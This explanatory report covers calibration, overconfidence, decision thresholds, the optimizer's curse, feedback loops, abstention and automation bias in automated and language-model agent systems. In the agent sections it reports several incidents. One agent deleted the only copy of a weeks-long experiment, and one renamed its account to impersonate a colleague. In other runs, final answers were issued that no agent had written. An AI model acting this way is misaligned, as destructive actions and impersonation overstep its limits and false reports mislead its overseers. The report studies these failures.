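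The researchers tested eight small language models on four datasets of multiple-choice or classification questions, using 12 configurations that combined three number formats with four temperatures. They aimed for the answer sets to contain the right answer 90% of the time. In one test on difficult academic questions, the models ran with 4-bit weights at a temperature of 0.5. Coverage averaged 90.2% when the researchers had calibrated the answer sets in that configuration, but 63.9% when they had calibrated them in one of the other 11, with a low of 50.8%. The questions and the trained models were the same throughout.

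A short calculation shows the effect of temperature. Suppose calibration at a temperature of 1 leads to the rule "include every answer with a probability of at least 0.1". On one question, the model assigns a probability of 0.15 to the right answer and 0.85 to a wrong one, so the set includes both. At a temperature of 0.5, the same scores produce probabilities of 0.03 and 0.97, and the set no longer includes the right answer. At a temperature of 2, unlikely answers become more probable, so the sets grow and may contain the right answer more often than required.

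The figure of 63.9% comes from an unfavourable setting, since low temperatures caused most of the failures. With other combinations of model and dataset, coverage fell only slightly or exceeded the target. The obvious remedy is to recalibrate whenever the configuration changes. If the current configuration is unknown, a company can calibrate separately for each possible one and apply the most cautious threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this preserves the target coverage for every configuration on the list, but the sets become larger than most configurations require.

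### How far the results apply to real changes

Most of the shifts in these experiments made the task harder, and confidence usually fell less than accuracy did. This happened with distorted photographs, cloudy satellite images and questions on unfamiliar subjects. Corrections fitted only to the original data did not reliably prevent it. Among the remedies for image classifiers, averaging the predictions of networks that make different mistakes has the broadest support, but it can fail when the networks share most of their parts, as the experiments on satellite encoders show.

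Some shifts harm accuracy and calibration more than others. In the satellite experiments, motion blur at the third level of severity left the 16 encoders with an average accuracy of 0.66, and 13 of them had an ECE below 0.2. Sensor noise at the same nominal level reduced average accuracy to 0.15 and raised the ECE of seven encoders above 0.6. The ranking of methods also depends on the shift. Roschewitz and colleagues tested a correction that lowers confidence for images unlike the training data. It helped considerably on mammograms from a new scanner, made some classifiers of tissue slides worse, and had little effect on several other tasks.

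A shift towards easier cases would probably make a system underconfident. If a hospital fits a system to patients with doubtful scans and then uses it on everyone, many of the new scans will be plainly healthy, and the confidence it learned from the doubtful ones may be too low. Benchmarks seldom include such shifts, so their results don't show that every change in the data causes overconfidence.

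Artificial corruption can also be more severe than ordinary changes in use. Lehmann and colleagues cite EarthShift, a benchmark with real changes of region, sensor and date, where accuracy fell by roughly 15% to 20%. Accuracy fell by about 60% under the third level of artificial cloud. EarthShift measured accuracy but not calibration, so it is uncertain how overconfident the same models would have been.

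The image corruptions also don't change the correct label, so none of the satellite experiments tested how confident a classifier is when a photograph is sharp and cloudless but out of date.

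## How an uncertain output becomes an action

An overconfident output does harm only when a person or a program acts on it, and that usually depends on whether the stated confidence exceeds some threshold.

### The threshold rule

Suppose that acting on an output brings a gain of B if the output is right and a loss of C if it is wrong, while doing nothing brings zero. If the output has a probability p of being right, the expected value of acting is

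pB − (1 − p)C = (B + C) · (p − C/(B + C)).

The expected value of acting is positive only if p exceeds C/(B + C), so that ratio is the threshold. Kalai and colleagues proposed the same rule for scoring exams, with B = 1, so a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer gives a threshold of 0.75.

Suppose an agency sends bills for debts, gaining 1 unit from each correct bill and losing 9 from each wrong one. It can expect to gain from sending a bill only if the probability that the bill is correct is above 9/(1 + 9) = 0.9. If its system states a confidence of 0.95, the agency expects to gain 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 units per bill. If only 80% of those bills are correct, it loses 1 unit per bill on average, because 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0.

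The same overconfidence can be harmless. If a wrong bill costs only 1 unit, the threshold is 0.5, and both the stated probability of 0.95 and the true probability of 0.80 exceed it. The agency gains 0.6 units per bill instead of the expected 0.9, but sending the bills is still the right choice. If a wrong bill costs 49 units, the threshold is 0.98, and the agency sends no bills at either probability. Miscalibration changes the action only when the threshold lies between the stated probability and the true one.

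The threshold also depends on whose losses count. An agency that considers only its own postage and refunds may set C at 1, although the recipient of a wrong bill loses far more.

Under this rule, acting can be right even when the success rate is low. *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* criticises a program by the software company Epic that warned hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because 88% of its alerts were false. Acting on such an alert is still worthwhile if the benefit of catching a real case is more than 88/12, or about 7.3, times the harm of a false alarm. But frequent alerts add to the workload of doctors and nurses, so each false alarm may do more harm when there are many of them.

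In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether language models apply a rule of this kind. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, so the threshold for accepting was 0.5. They chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it would complete successfully would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

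The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures and made almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. It was still overconfident and no better at ranking the contracts by difficulty, but had mainly become more cautious, which suggests that a stricter threshold can partly make up for overconfidence.

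### Uncertainty lost between stages

Most automated decisions pass through several programs, and a probability can be lost between them. Suppose one program compares tax records with benefit claims and finds a 0.7 probability that two records belong to the same person. Its cut-off is 0.5, so it stores only the label "match". A second program then calculates a debt, which is right 95% of the time if the records really match and always wrong if they don't. Because the label contains no probability, the second program treats the match as certain and reports 0.95 confidence in the debt.

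The correct probability is 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. With the agency's threshold of 0.9, each such bill has an expected loss of 10 × (0.9 − 0.665) = 2.35 units. Both programs may have worked as their designers intended. A cut-off of 0.5 could be sensible for choosing which files a clerk should open, but it is far too low for sending a bill. Storing the probability beside the label would fix the problem if the second program used it.

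Some evidence never enters the system because the form has no place for it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a book on fairness in machine learning, describes an automated assessment of whether ill people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. In the field for foot problems, an assessor entered that one person had none, because that person was an amputee. The entry was literally true, but a program that read only that field would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

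An automated system can issue an answer even after part of it has crashed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines failed runs by language-model agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A user who saw only that answer could not have known that the work had stopped.

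Agents can also lose track of uncertainty in their own notes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes runs in which an early table or assumption is wrong and later steps reuse it as if it were correct. The result can be consistent but wrong, so checking the later steps for contradictions may not reveal the error.

### Errors over many steps

If a task has 20 steps, each 95% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A system that reports only its confidence in the last step would report 95%.

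In practice, errors are not independent. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 agent runs on software engineering, computer use and scientific tasks. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

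If the software engineering rates held throughout a long run, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong, close to the 5% in the example. But 53% of 20-step runs would contain no errors, compared with 37% if errors occurred independently at the same rate. Clustering leaves more runs free of errors, but those that go wrong contain more errors on average.

A wrong step doesn't always ruin the result either. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *TRAJDEBUG* that some errors in failed runs are repaired later and others remain harmless. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a clear first mistake. If 36% of runs are flawless and succeed, and 30.5% of the others recover, the overall success rate is about 55%.

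Checking every step can help much more if the checker makes different mistakes from the original system. Suppose a checker corrects 90% of the errors and never rejects correct work. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance that all 20 steps are right rises to 0.90. If the checker shares most of the original system's mistakes and corrects only 20% of the errors, the chance is only 0.44.

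### Choosing the best-looking option

Many systems estimate the value of several options and act on the highest estimate. Suppose 100 options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the 100 averages about 2.5 units, so the chosen option will return about 2.5 units less than estimated, on average.

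James Smith and Robert Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) cites figures from their paper that put the average overestimate at 0.85 units for three worthless options and 1.54 for ten.

The curse also affects options that have some value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, but its true value is no higher. The chosen option's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate. That error averages zero, so the chosen option's overestimate can't be negative on average.

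Large real differences between the options weaken the curse, because errors are then less likely to determine the choice. For three options whose true values are one unit apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 units, and for options three units apart it is 0.07. The 2006 paper gave these figures as 0.22 and zero, but Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced them in *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* after finding an error in their simulation. Shared errors also weaken the curse, because a mistake that raises every estimate equally doesn't affect which option looks best.

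*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the problem is the inflated estimate of the chosen option's value, and that the choice itself need not be bad. The estimate matters when a system also decides whether to act at all. If carrying out an option uses up 1 unit of value, the best-looking of the 100 worthless options has an estimated net gain of 1.5 but an actual net loss of 1.

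The Bayesian remedy is to pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. Suppose the true values of the 100 options vary around zero with a standard deviation of one unit, as much as the errors do. The highest estimate then averages about 3.5 units, and halving it gives that option's expected true value, about 1.8. But the correction requires knowing how much the true values vary, and Ben-Haim asks where that knowledge should come from.

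Calibration on past data doesn't prevent the curse. Suppose an agency assigns refugees to one of two cities, and the choice of city has no effect on anyone's chance of finding work. The model's predictions are as follows:

| Share of people | True chance of work | Prediction, city 1 | Prediction, city 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
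| 25% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When the agency assigns people at random, the model is perfectly calibrated. Half of those with a prediction of 0.6 have a true 0.7 chance of finding work and half have a 0.5 chance, so 60% of them find work. If the agency instead sends everyone to the city with the higher prediction, the average prediction rises by 10%, from 0.50 to 0.55, but the employment rate stays at 0.50.

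Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found a much larger effect in realistic synthetic data on refugees. They built the data so that no assignment could do better than chance, yet a published evaluation method estimated employment gains of around 60%. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*, 53 relied on this kind of method, which uses a model's own predictions to estimate the benefit of acting on them.

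The experiment shows that a reported gain of this size is weak evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't show that real refugee programmes bring none. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, the developers of one assignment algorithm produced new estimates that avoid the problem.

### Volume and delay

The number of wrong actions before the first correction is the error rate multiplied by the number of actions per day and the number of days before someone intervenes. Suppose 10% of an agency's bills are wrong, and 60 working days pass before complaints lead to a correction. A clerk who sends 20 bills a day will have sent 120 wrong ones. A program that sends 2,000 a day will have sent 12,000 at the same error rate. If the agency limited the program to 20 bills a day for the first 60 days, it could discover the problem after 120 wrong bills.

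A program's errors are also more alike. If 50 clerks apply a new rule, a few may misunderstand it, and differences between their decisions may reveal the mistake. A program with the same error applies it to every case, so its decisions are consistent and comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake.

*The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* describes an algorithm that Dutch authorities introduced in 2013 and used for more than six years to detect childcare benefit fraud. Its output led to false accusations against 30,000 parents. Many accusations resulted from incorrect data, but the parents had no way to find this out, which removed one of the fastest ways to correct the errors.

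### Actions that shape the data

The operators of a system may never discover its errors if the system's own actions determine which outcomes they observe. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 bills, 300 of them wrong, and counts a bill as right unless the recipient objects. If half the people with wrong bills pay without objecting, the agency records 85% accuracy, although the true figure is 70%. Recalibrating the system on these records would set its confidence at 0.85.

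*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models such feedback mathematically. A police officer chooses between two areas by drawing a ball from an urn, where each colour represents an area. She puts the ball back, visits the area, and adds another ball of the same colour if she finds a crime. The urn represents the system's record of where crime occurs, and she uses that record to choose where to look next.

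If crime is equally common in both areas, the officer's patrols should settle at an even split, but they settle at a random one that depends on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely in the long run, including one that sends nearly all patrols to one area. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the second area eventually receives all the patrols.

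"Eventually" can mean a very long time. In this model, if the urn starts with equal numbers of both colours, the second area's balls must multiply about 30-billion-fold before the one-point difference alone brings that area 90% of the patrols. Over any realistic period, the starting record and early luck matter much more than that difference. With rates of 10% and 20%, however, 81-fold growth is enough.

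The runaway result also assumes that all the data come from patrols. Adding independent reports from residents reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. In the 10% and 11% example, if reports count as much as patrol findings, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives the first area 46.4% of the patrols, close to its proper share of 47.6%. If patrol findings have nine times the weight of reports, its share falls to 37.6%. The researchers also show how to change the input data so that such a system can learn the true rates.

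Actions can also distort a system's test results. One of the sepsis program's inputs was whether a patient had received antibiotics, which doctors prescribe after diagnosing sepsis. The developer counted warnings about patients who had already received antibiotics as successes, although these warnings came too late to be useful.

### Overconfidence in language-model agents

Agents combine several of these mechanisms, since a single run can involve dozens of steps and each action changes the agent's next input. An agent's confidence matters especially when it decides whether to start a task or whether its work is ready to use.

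*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from late 2025 on 100 difficult programming tasks. Separate copies of each model estimated the probability of success, both at several points during the work and after it was finished. The copies could read the code but not run it.

| Model | Tasks solved | Confidence at 25% of the steps | At 50% | At 75% | After finishing |
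|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The models' confidence fell as they worked, and Claude Opus 4.5 was underconfident at the 75% point. But confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so the drop was of little use for deciding which runs to stop. Confidence was higher again when the models reviewed a finished solution. The researchers suggest that plausible-looking code distracts from the difficulty of the task.

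A company that accepted every finished solution with a stated confidence of at least 0.7 would have accepted 72% of the failed ones. When the researchers told the models to look for bugs instead of asking whether the solution was right, this share fell to 45%. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the instruction lowered confidence by about the same amount for good and bad solutions. Platt scaling made that model's confidence far better calibrated, but the model's AUROC was only 0.58, so recalibrated confidence would stay near 35% for most solutions. With the same 0.7 threshold, the company would then reject the bad code along with nearly all the good code.

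Agents don't always become less confident as they work. Barkan and colleagues asked agents for a new estimate after every action on an easier set of programming tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The two experiments used different models, tasks and prompts, and in one of them a separate copy of the model did the judging, so they don't show which difference matters.

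Measures of how well confidence separates success from failure can also mislead. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested a small Qwen model on simulated household tasks, of which it completed 20.1%. The model's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.79 across all steps, but because failed attempts differ in length from successful ones, a formula that uses only the step number can score as well or better. In a test with the model's randomness switched off, its stated confidence was exactly 0.50 at the start of every task.

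After a first mistake, agents often continue as if nothing had happened. Rahman and colleagues found that the agents never noticed the mistake in 38.5% of such runs. In 84.1% of failed runs on software and computer tasks, the last step looked correct on its own, so checking only that step would have missed the failure.

Good feedback can make up for poor self-assessment. In software engineering, agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed many errors. In computer use, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks.

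Wang and colleagues traced errors through 95 failed runs of systems with several cooperating agents. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of these no agent acted on it. The paper also describes an earlier example in which an agent needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

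The percentages come only from failed runs, which a language model annotated. The sample excludes runs in which agents used the contrary evidence and succeeded, so it can't show how often agents ignore such evidence in general. But many of the failures could have been avoided with information already on record.

### The general argument about automation

The claim that automation turns a data problem into a decision failure combines five premises:

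- The data are wrong or too weak to settle the question.
- This weakness disappears before the decision, because the system is overconfident or a program discards the probability.
- The action threshold lies between the stated probability and the one that the evidence supports.
- The action causes harm before anyone corrects it.
- People working without the automated system would have been more likely to notice the weakness and hold back.

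Data can be bad without automation, though feedback from a system's actions can make them worse. Systems often discard uncertainty, but this is avoidable, since a program can store probabilities and dates as easily as labels. Overconfidence changes a decision when the threshold for acting lies between the probability the system reports and the one the evidence supports. That threshold depends on the consequences of the action, so the same estimate may be good enough for sending a polite enquiry but not for seizing money. Whether an error causes harm before it is corrected depends on how many actions the system takes, how long correction takes and how easily someone can undo the actions.

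The comparison with people is the hardest premise to establish, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the system. In the Dutch example, staff had reviewed every case before the algorithm arrived, but the authorities removed that review when they introduced the algorithm, so the harm may be due to either change or to the combination. The evidence supports the narrower claim that automation makes decision failures more likely when it removes information or checks that the earlier process had.

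One objection is that manual bureaucracies spread errors too. A clerk can copy a wrong address into ten files, and an official who follows a rule may refuse to consider anything outside it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* accepts that bureaucracies can be as capricious as individuals, and credits automation with applying a rule the same way every time.

The chapter's reply is that automation can remove the procedures bureaucracies often have for challenging decisions. A loan applicant can tell a loan officer that her credit file contains a mistake, but an online form may give her nowhere to say so. This answers the objection only where such procedures existed and worked. If a manual office ignored every complaint, replacing it with a program that did the same would remove no protection, though the program could make more errors by handling more cases.

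Statistical rules often predict better than human experts on average, but they may still not be accurate enough to act on. Suppose clerks are right about 80% of the debts they bill and a program is right about 85%, while the threshold for billing is 90%. The clerks lose an average of 1 unit per bill and the program loses 0.5. If the program sends 100 times as many bills, its total loss is 50 times as large. If it were right 95% of the time, the greater volume would multiply its gains, and it would be a mistake not to automate.

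The advantage over people also has to hold in use. The developer of a program that predicted whether Toronto's beaches were safe for swimming claimed it was more than 90% accurate. According to *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, beaches stayed open on most of the days when the water was unsafe, and the program was less accurate than the daily water tests used before.

Defenders of automation can also argue that its errors are easier to find and reverse. This argument is strong for fixed rules, because once an agency finds a mistake in a formula, it can rerun the formula on every past case and identify everyone affected. Doing the same for the decisions of 50 clerks would be far harder.

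The argument is weaker for agents, even when they record every step. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs in which the decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end. The best method tested on the full set identified the exact step in 24.1% of runs. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, the best of six large models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs. But a small model trained for this purpose did better, so such errors may become easier to find.

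Some errors can't be reversed even after someone finds them. Rahman and colleagues identified 65 unsafe actions by agents, of which 75% were irreversible. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved. An agency can refund a wrongly collected debt, but the refund doesn't undo an eviction that resulted from the collection. Errors that would be easy to find can also persist if nobody looks for them. Toronto's officials never checked the beach program's performance during the summer they used it.

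## Abstention and human review

An agency that doubts whether a bill is correct can send it, drop it, or abstain. Abstaining means that the program leaves the decision to someone else, such as a clerk who telephones the recipient. An agency that drops every doubtful bill loses the money from the correct ones, while a clerk can find out which ones to send.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule is to abstain when the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from abstaining. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) traces this rule to work by Chow in 1970.

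Take the agency that gains 1 unit from each correct bill and loses 9 from each wrong one. Suppose a clerk's check costs 0.2 units and always reveals the truth. If a bill has a probability p of being correct, each option has an expected cost compared with knowing the truth for free:

- Sending the bill costs 9(1 − p), because it may be wrong.
- Dropping it costs p, because it may have been correct.
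- Passing it to the clerk costs 0.2.

The agency should send bills with p above 1 − 0.2/9 = 0.978, where sending costs less than the check, drop those with p below 0.2, where dropping costs less, and pass the rest to the clerk. For the bill in the last section, with a probability of 0.665, sending costs 3.0 units, dropping 0.67 and checking 0.2. Having a clerk raises the threshold for sending bills automatically from 0.9 to 0.978. If the check cost more than 0.9 units, the agency should never use it, because either sending or dropping would always cost 0.9 units or less.

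When every error costs the same amount C and abstaining costs A, the rule is to abstain if p < 1 − A/C.

### Error rate and coverage

These costs often can't be quantified, but an operator can still examine how the error rate changes with coverage, the share of cases the system answers. Raising the confidence threshold normally lowers both, and plotting error rate against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

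Ortiz measured such a curve for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that accepts images and text. The model answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and stated its confidence in each answer. The table shows four points on the curve, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| Threshold | Coverage | Error rate | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 23.6% | 226 | 70 | 4 |
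| 0.63 | 87.7% | 17.9% | 216 | 47 | 37 |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% | 173 | 18 | 109 |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% | 51 | 1 | 248 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.71 removed 52 wrong answers and 53 right ones. Raising it further to 0.92 removed 17 wrong answers and 122 right ones. Of the four thresholds, 0.71 is best if a wrong answer is five times as bad as an abstention, and 0.92 is best if it is 20 times as bad.

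The shape of the curve depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If both had the same distribution of confidence, a higher threshold would reduce coverage without improving the error rate. Calibration matters for choosing a point on the curve, because Chow's rule expresses the threshold as a probability and the operator has to apply it to the system's stated confidence.

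### When the confidence is wrong

Suppose the agency's program assigns a confidence of 0.99 to a group of bills, but only 80% of them are correct. The program sends them all, at an expected cost of 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 units each, nine times the cost of a check. The clerk never sees these bills, so the most overconfident outputs are the most likely to escape review.

A system that abstains only below a confidence threshold can still answer when a fact it needs is missing. Li and colleagues tested a model on questions that require a chain of facts. Before they trained it to judge its evidence, its average confidence without the last fact was high enough to pass a threshold of 0.7, although its answers were nearly always wrong.

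Ortiz tested a milder loss of evidence by repeating the 300 video questions with six frames from each video instead of up to 18. With no threshold, the error rate rose from 23.6% to 27.4%. With a threshold of 0.71, the error rate hardly changed, at 9.4% and 9.3%, but more abstentions reduced coverage from 63.7% to 53.7%. The threshold therefore still controlled errors on average.

The paper nevertheless concludes that the model's confidence doesn't track the evidence, because median confidence stayed at 0.9 after two thirds of the frames were removed. This argument is weak because, as the paper acknowledges, frames from the same video repeat much of the same information. The proper test is whether confidence falls as much as accuracy does. Accuracy fell by about four percentage points and average confidence by about three. In the paper's own example, a question about how one dog holds another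 down, the model switched to a wrong answer when given six frames, but its confidence also fell from 1.00 to 0.70, just low enough for the threshold to reject the answer.

Two other results fit the conclusion better. On descriptive questions, such as what or who appears in the video, coverage at the 0.71 threshold stayed at 81% while the error rate rose from 7.4% to 13.6%. That is an increase from 6 errors to 11, though, so it could easily be due to chance. The study also collected token probabilities with a separate prompt. When the model saw only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability of its chosen answer fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. Overconfidence therefore rose from about five percentage points to about nine.

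The experiment tested one older model under a change that barely reduced accuracy. Heavy cloud in satellite images reduced accuracy far more, and confidence fell much less than it should have.

### Triggers that do not use confidence

A confidence threshold can't catch confident errors, so an operator also needs other criteria for when to stop. Ortiz recommends monitoring the input, for example by counting the frames. A program could reject any video with fewer than 12 frames, however confident the model is.

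For old records, the matching trigger is an age limit. Under the simple decay model, the probability that a record is still right falls to a required level τ after

t = ln(p₀/τ)/λ.

With p₀ = 0.98 and τ = 0.9, the formula gives the 20-month limit mentioned earlier for an address, but only two months for a phone number that changes at a rate of 50% a year. A date of birth needs no limit. A record that doesn't show when its data was originally observed should count as too old.

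Another kind of trigger checks whether the input is complete and resembles the data on which the system was tested. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes CORA, a program that answers dermatology questions from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. CORA judges whether the passages it has found are sufficient and searches again if they are not. Within three rounds, it found evidence it judged sufficient for only 2,207 of 4,855 questions, or 45.5%. A clinic that required this check would have to answer more than half of the questions another way. The researchers compared accuracy only on the questions that passed, so their results don't show how many errors the check would have prevented.

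Input checks and age limits catch different problems. A sharp satellite photograph from seven years ago passes any test of resemblance to past data, so an age limit is needed to reject it. A photograph taken through cloud this morning is recent enough to pass the age limit, but it fails the resemblance test.

A second source can help a program decide when to abstain and send a case to a person, if the two sources' errors are independent. Suppose a program answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an independent second source answers 90% correctly. They agree on 86% of cases, and 99.4% of those shared answers are right. The other 14% go to a person. If the second source copies the first, the two never disagree, so nobody reviews any cases and the error rate remains 5%.

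These triggers are designed for problems that somebody anticipated. Random audits can find the rest. An auditor picks cases at random, including those the system handled with high confidence, and checks them against new evidence. For a bill, that means contacting the recipient or the employer, since looking in the same database would only reproduce its mistakes. If an agency expects 2% of its bills to be wrong, an audit of 200 should find about four errors. Finding 20 would show that something had changed. Rarer errors require larger samples. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the auditor needs about 30 cases if 10% are wrong and about 300 if 1% are. Audits limit how long a fault lasts, but they come too late to prevent the first errors, including those found in the sample.

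### Automation bias

Passing a case to a person helps only if that person does better than the program. They may not, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output and overlook evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides this bias into commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

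Suppose a pharmacy's program warns about dangerous combinations of drugs. A pharmacist makes a commission error if she cancels a safe prescription because of a false warning, even though she could have checked the patient's file. She makes an omission error if she overlooks a dangerous combination because no warning appeared. Abstention encourages omission errors because a reviewer who sees only flagged cases may come to assume that the others are fine.

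AI advice can also make people less willing to abstain. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model almost always got wrong, so that any effect of its advice could not be a sensible response to a reliable tool.

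In the first experiment, people without the model withheld an answer on 36% of questions, and people who could consult it withheld on 6%. In a replication with prepared wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. The later experiments also measured accuracy. Among participants with no money at stake, those without the model got 27.5% of questions right and those with it got 9.2%. One experiment recorded their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 29.6 without the model and 75.9 with it.

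People with access to the advice answered more questions but got fewer right. Extra guesses alone can't explain this loss of accuracy, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct.

The researchers then paid 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for declining. Under this rule, answering makes sense only when the chance of being right is above 50%. In the fourth experiment, which reminded participants of the rule before every question, people with access to the model got 16% right and withheld 8%. If the accuracy figure counts all six questions, they got the other 76% wrong and lost an average of about 6 cents per question. People without access lost about half a cent per question, and declining every question would have lost nothing. The payments made people consult the model less and answer more accurately, so the deference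 was partly due to a lack of effort. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking, and the effect was just as strong.

The paper is a preprint, and its experiments didn't measure how often people decline when a tool is usually right. People may lose little by trusting it in that case, and the researchers found that newer models often answered most of the film questions correctly. The stakes in answering film trivia for 10 cents are also much lower than in making a diagnosis. As IBM Think points out, the experiments didn't test any safeguards, such as uncertainty labels or required review.

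### Trials with clinicians

Professionals, even very experienced ones, also defer to wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, readers at every level of experience gave the correct rating around 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the rate fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

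Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73.3%, and the others averaged 84.9%. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model. The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

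Explanations from AI systems may make human review worse. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested 111 medical students and found that misleading explanations lowered their accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a similar result from Jabbour and colleagues, who gave clinicians biased recommendations and found that adding visual explanations did not correct the harm.

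People can also ignore advice they should have taken. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors using GPT-4 with doctors using only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores of the 50 participants as 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. If a hospital had used these doctors to review the model's answers, the answers would have been worse on these cases.

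Most of this evidence comes from written cases, often with far more errors than a working product would make. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real care, looked for signs of copying by comparing the notes of doctors whose consultations had chatbot support with the notes of doctors who had none. A classifier could not tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a serious mistake.

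### Displaying confidence

One remedy is to show reviewers how confident the system is. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was right half the time. In eight puzzles the label matched whether the advice was right, with high confidence for right advice and low for wrong, and in seven the labels were reversed.

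Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the confidence labels matched whether the advice was correct, and by 2 points where the labels were reversed. Reversed labels led people to follow wrong advice marked high-confidence and reject correct advice marked low-confidence. The 20-point gain is probably close to the most that a label can achieve, because the matching labels always showed whether to take the advice, and no real system's confidence is that reliable. Participants saw both kinds of label in the same session, so they had little chance to learn when to distrust them.

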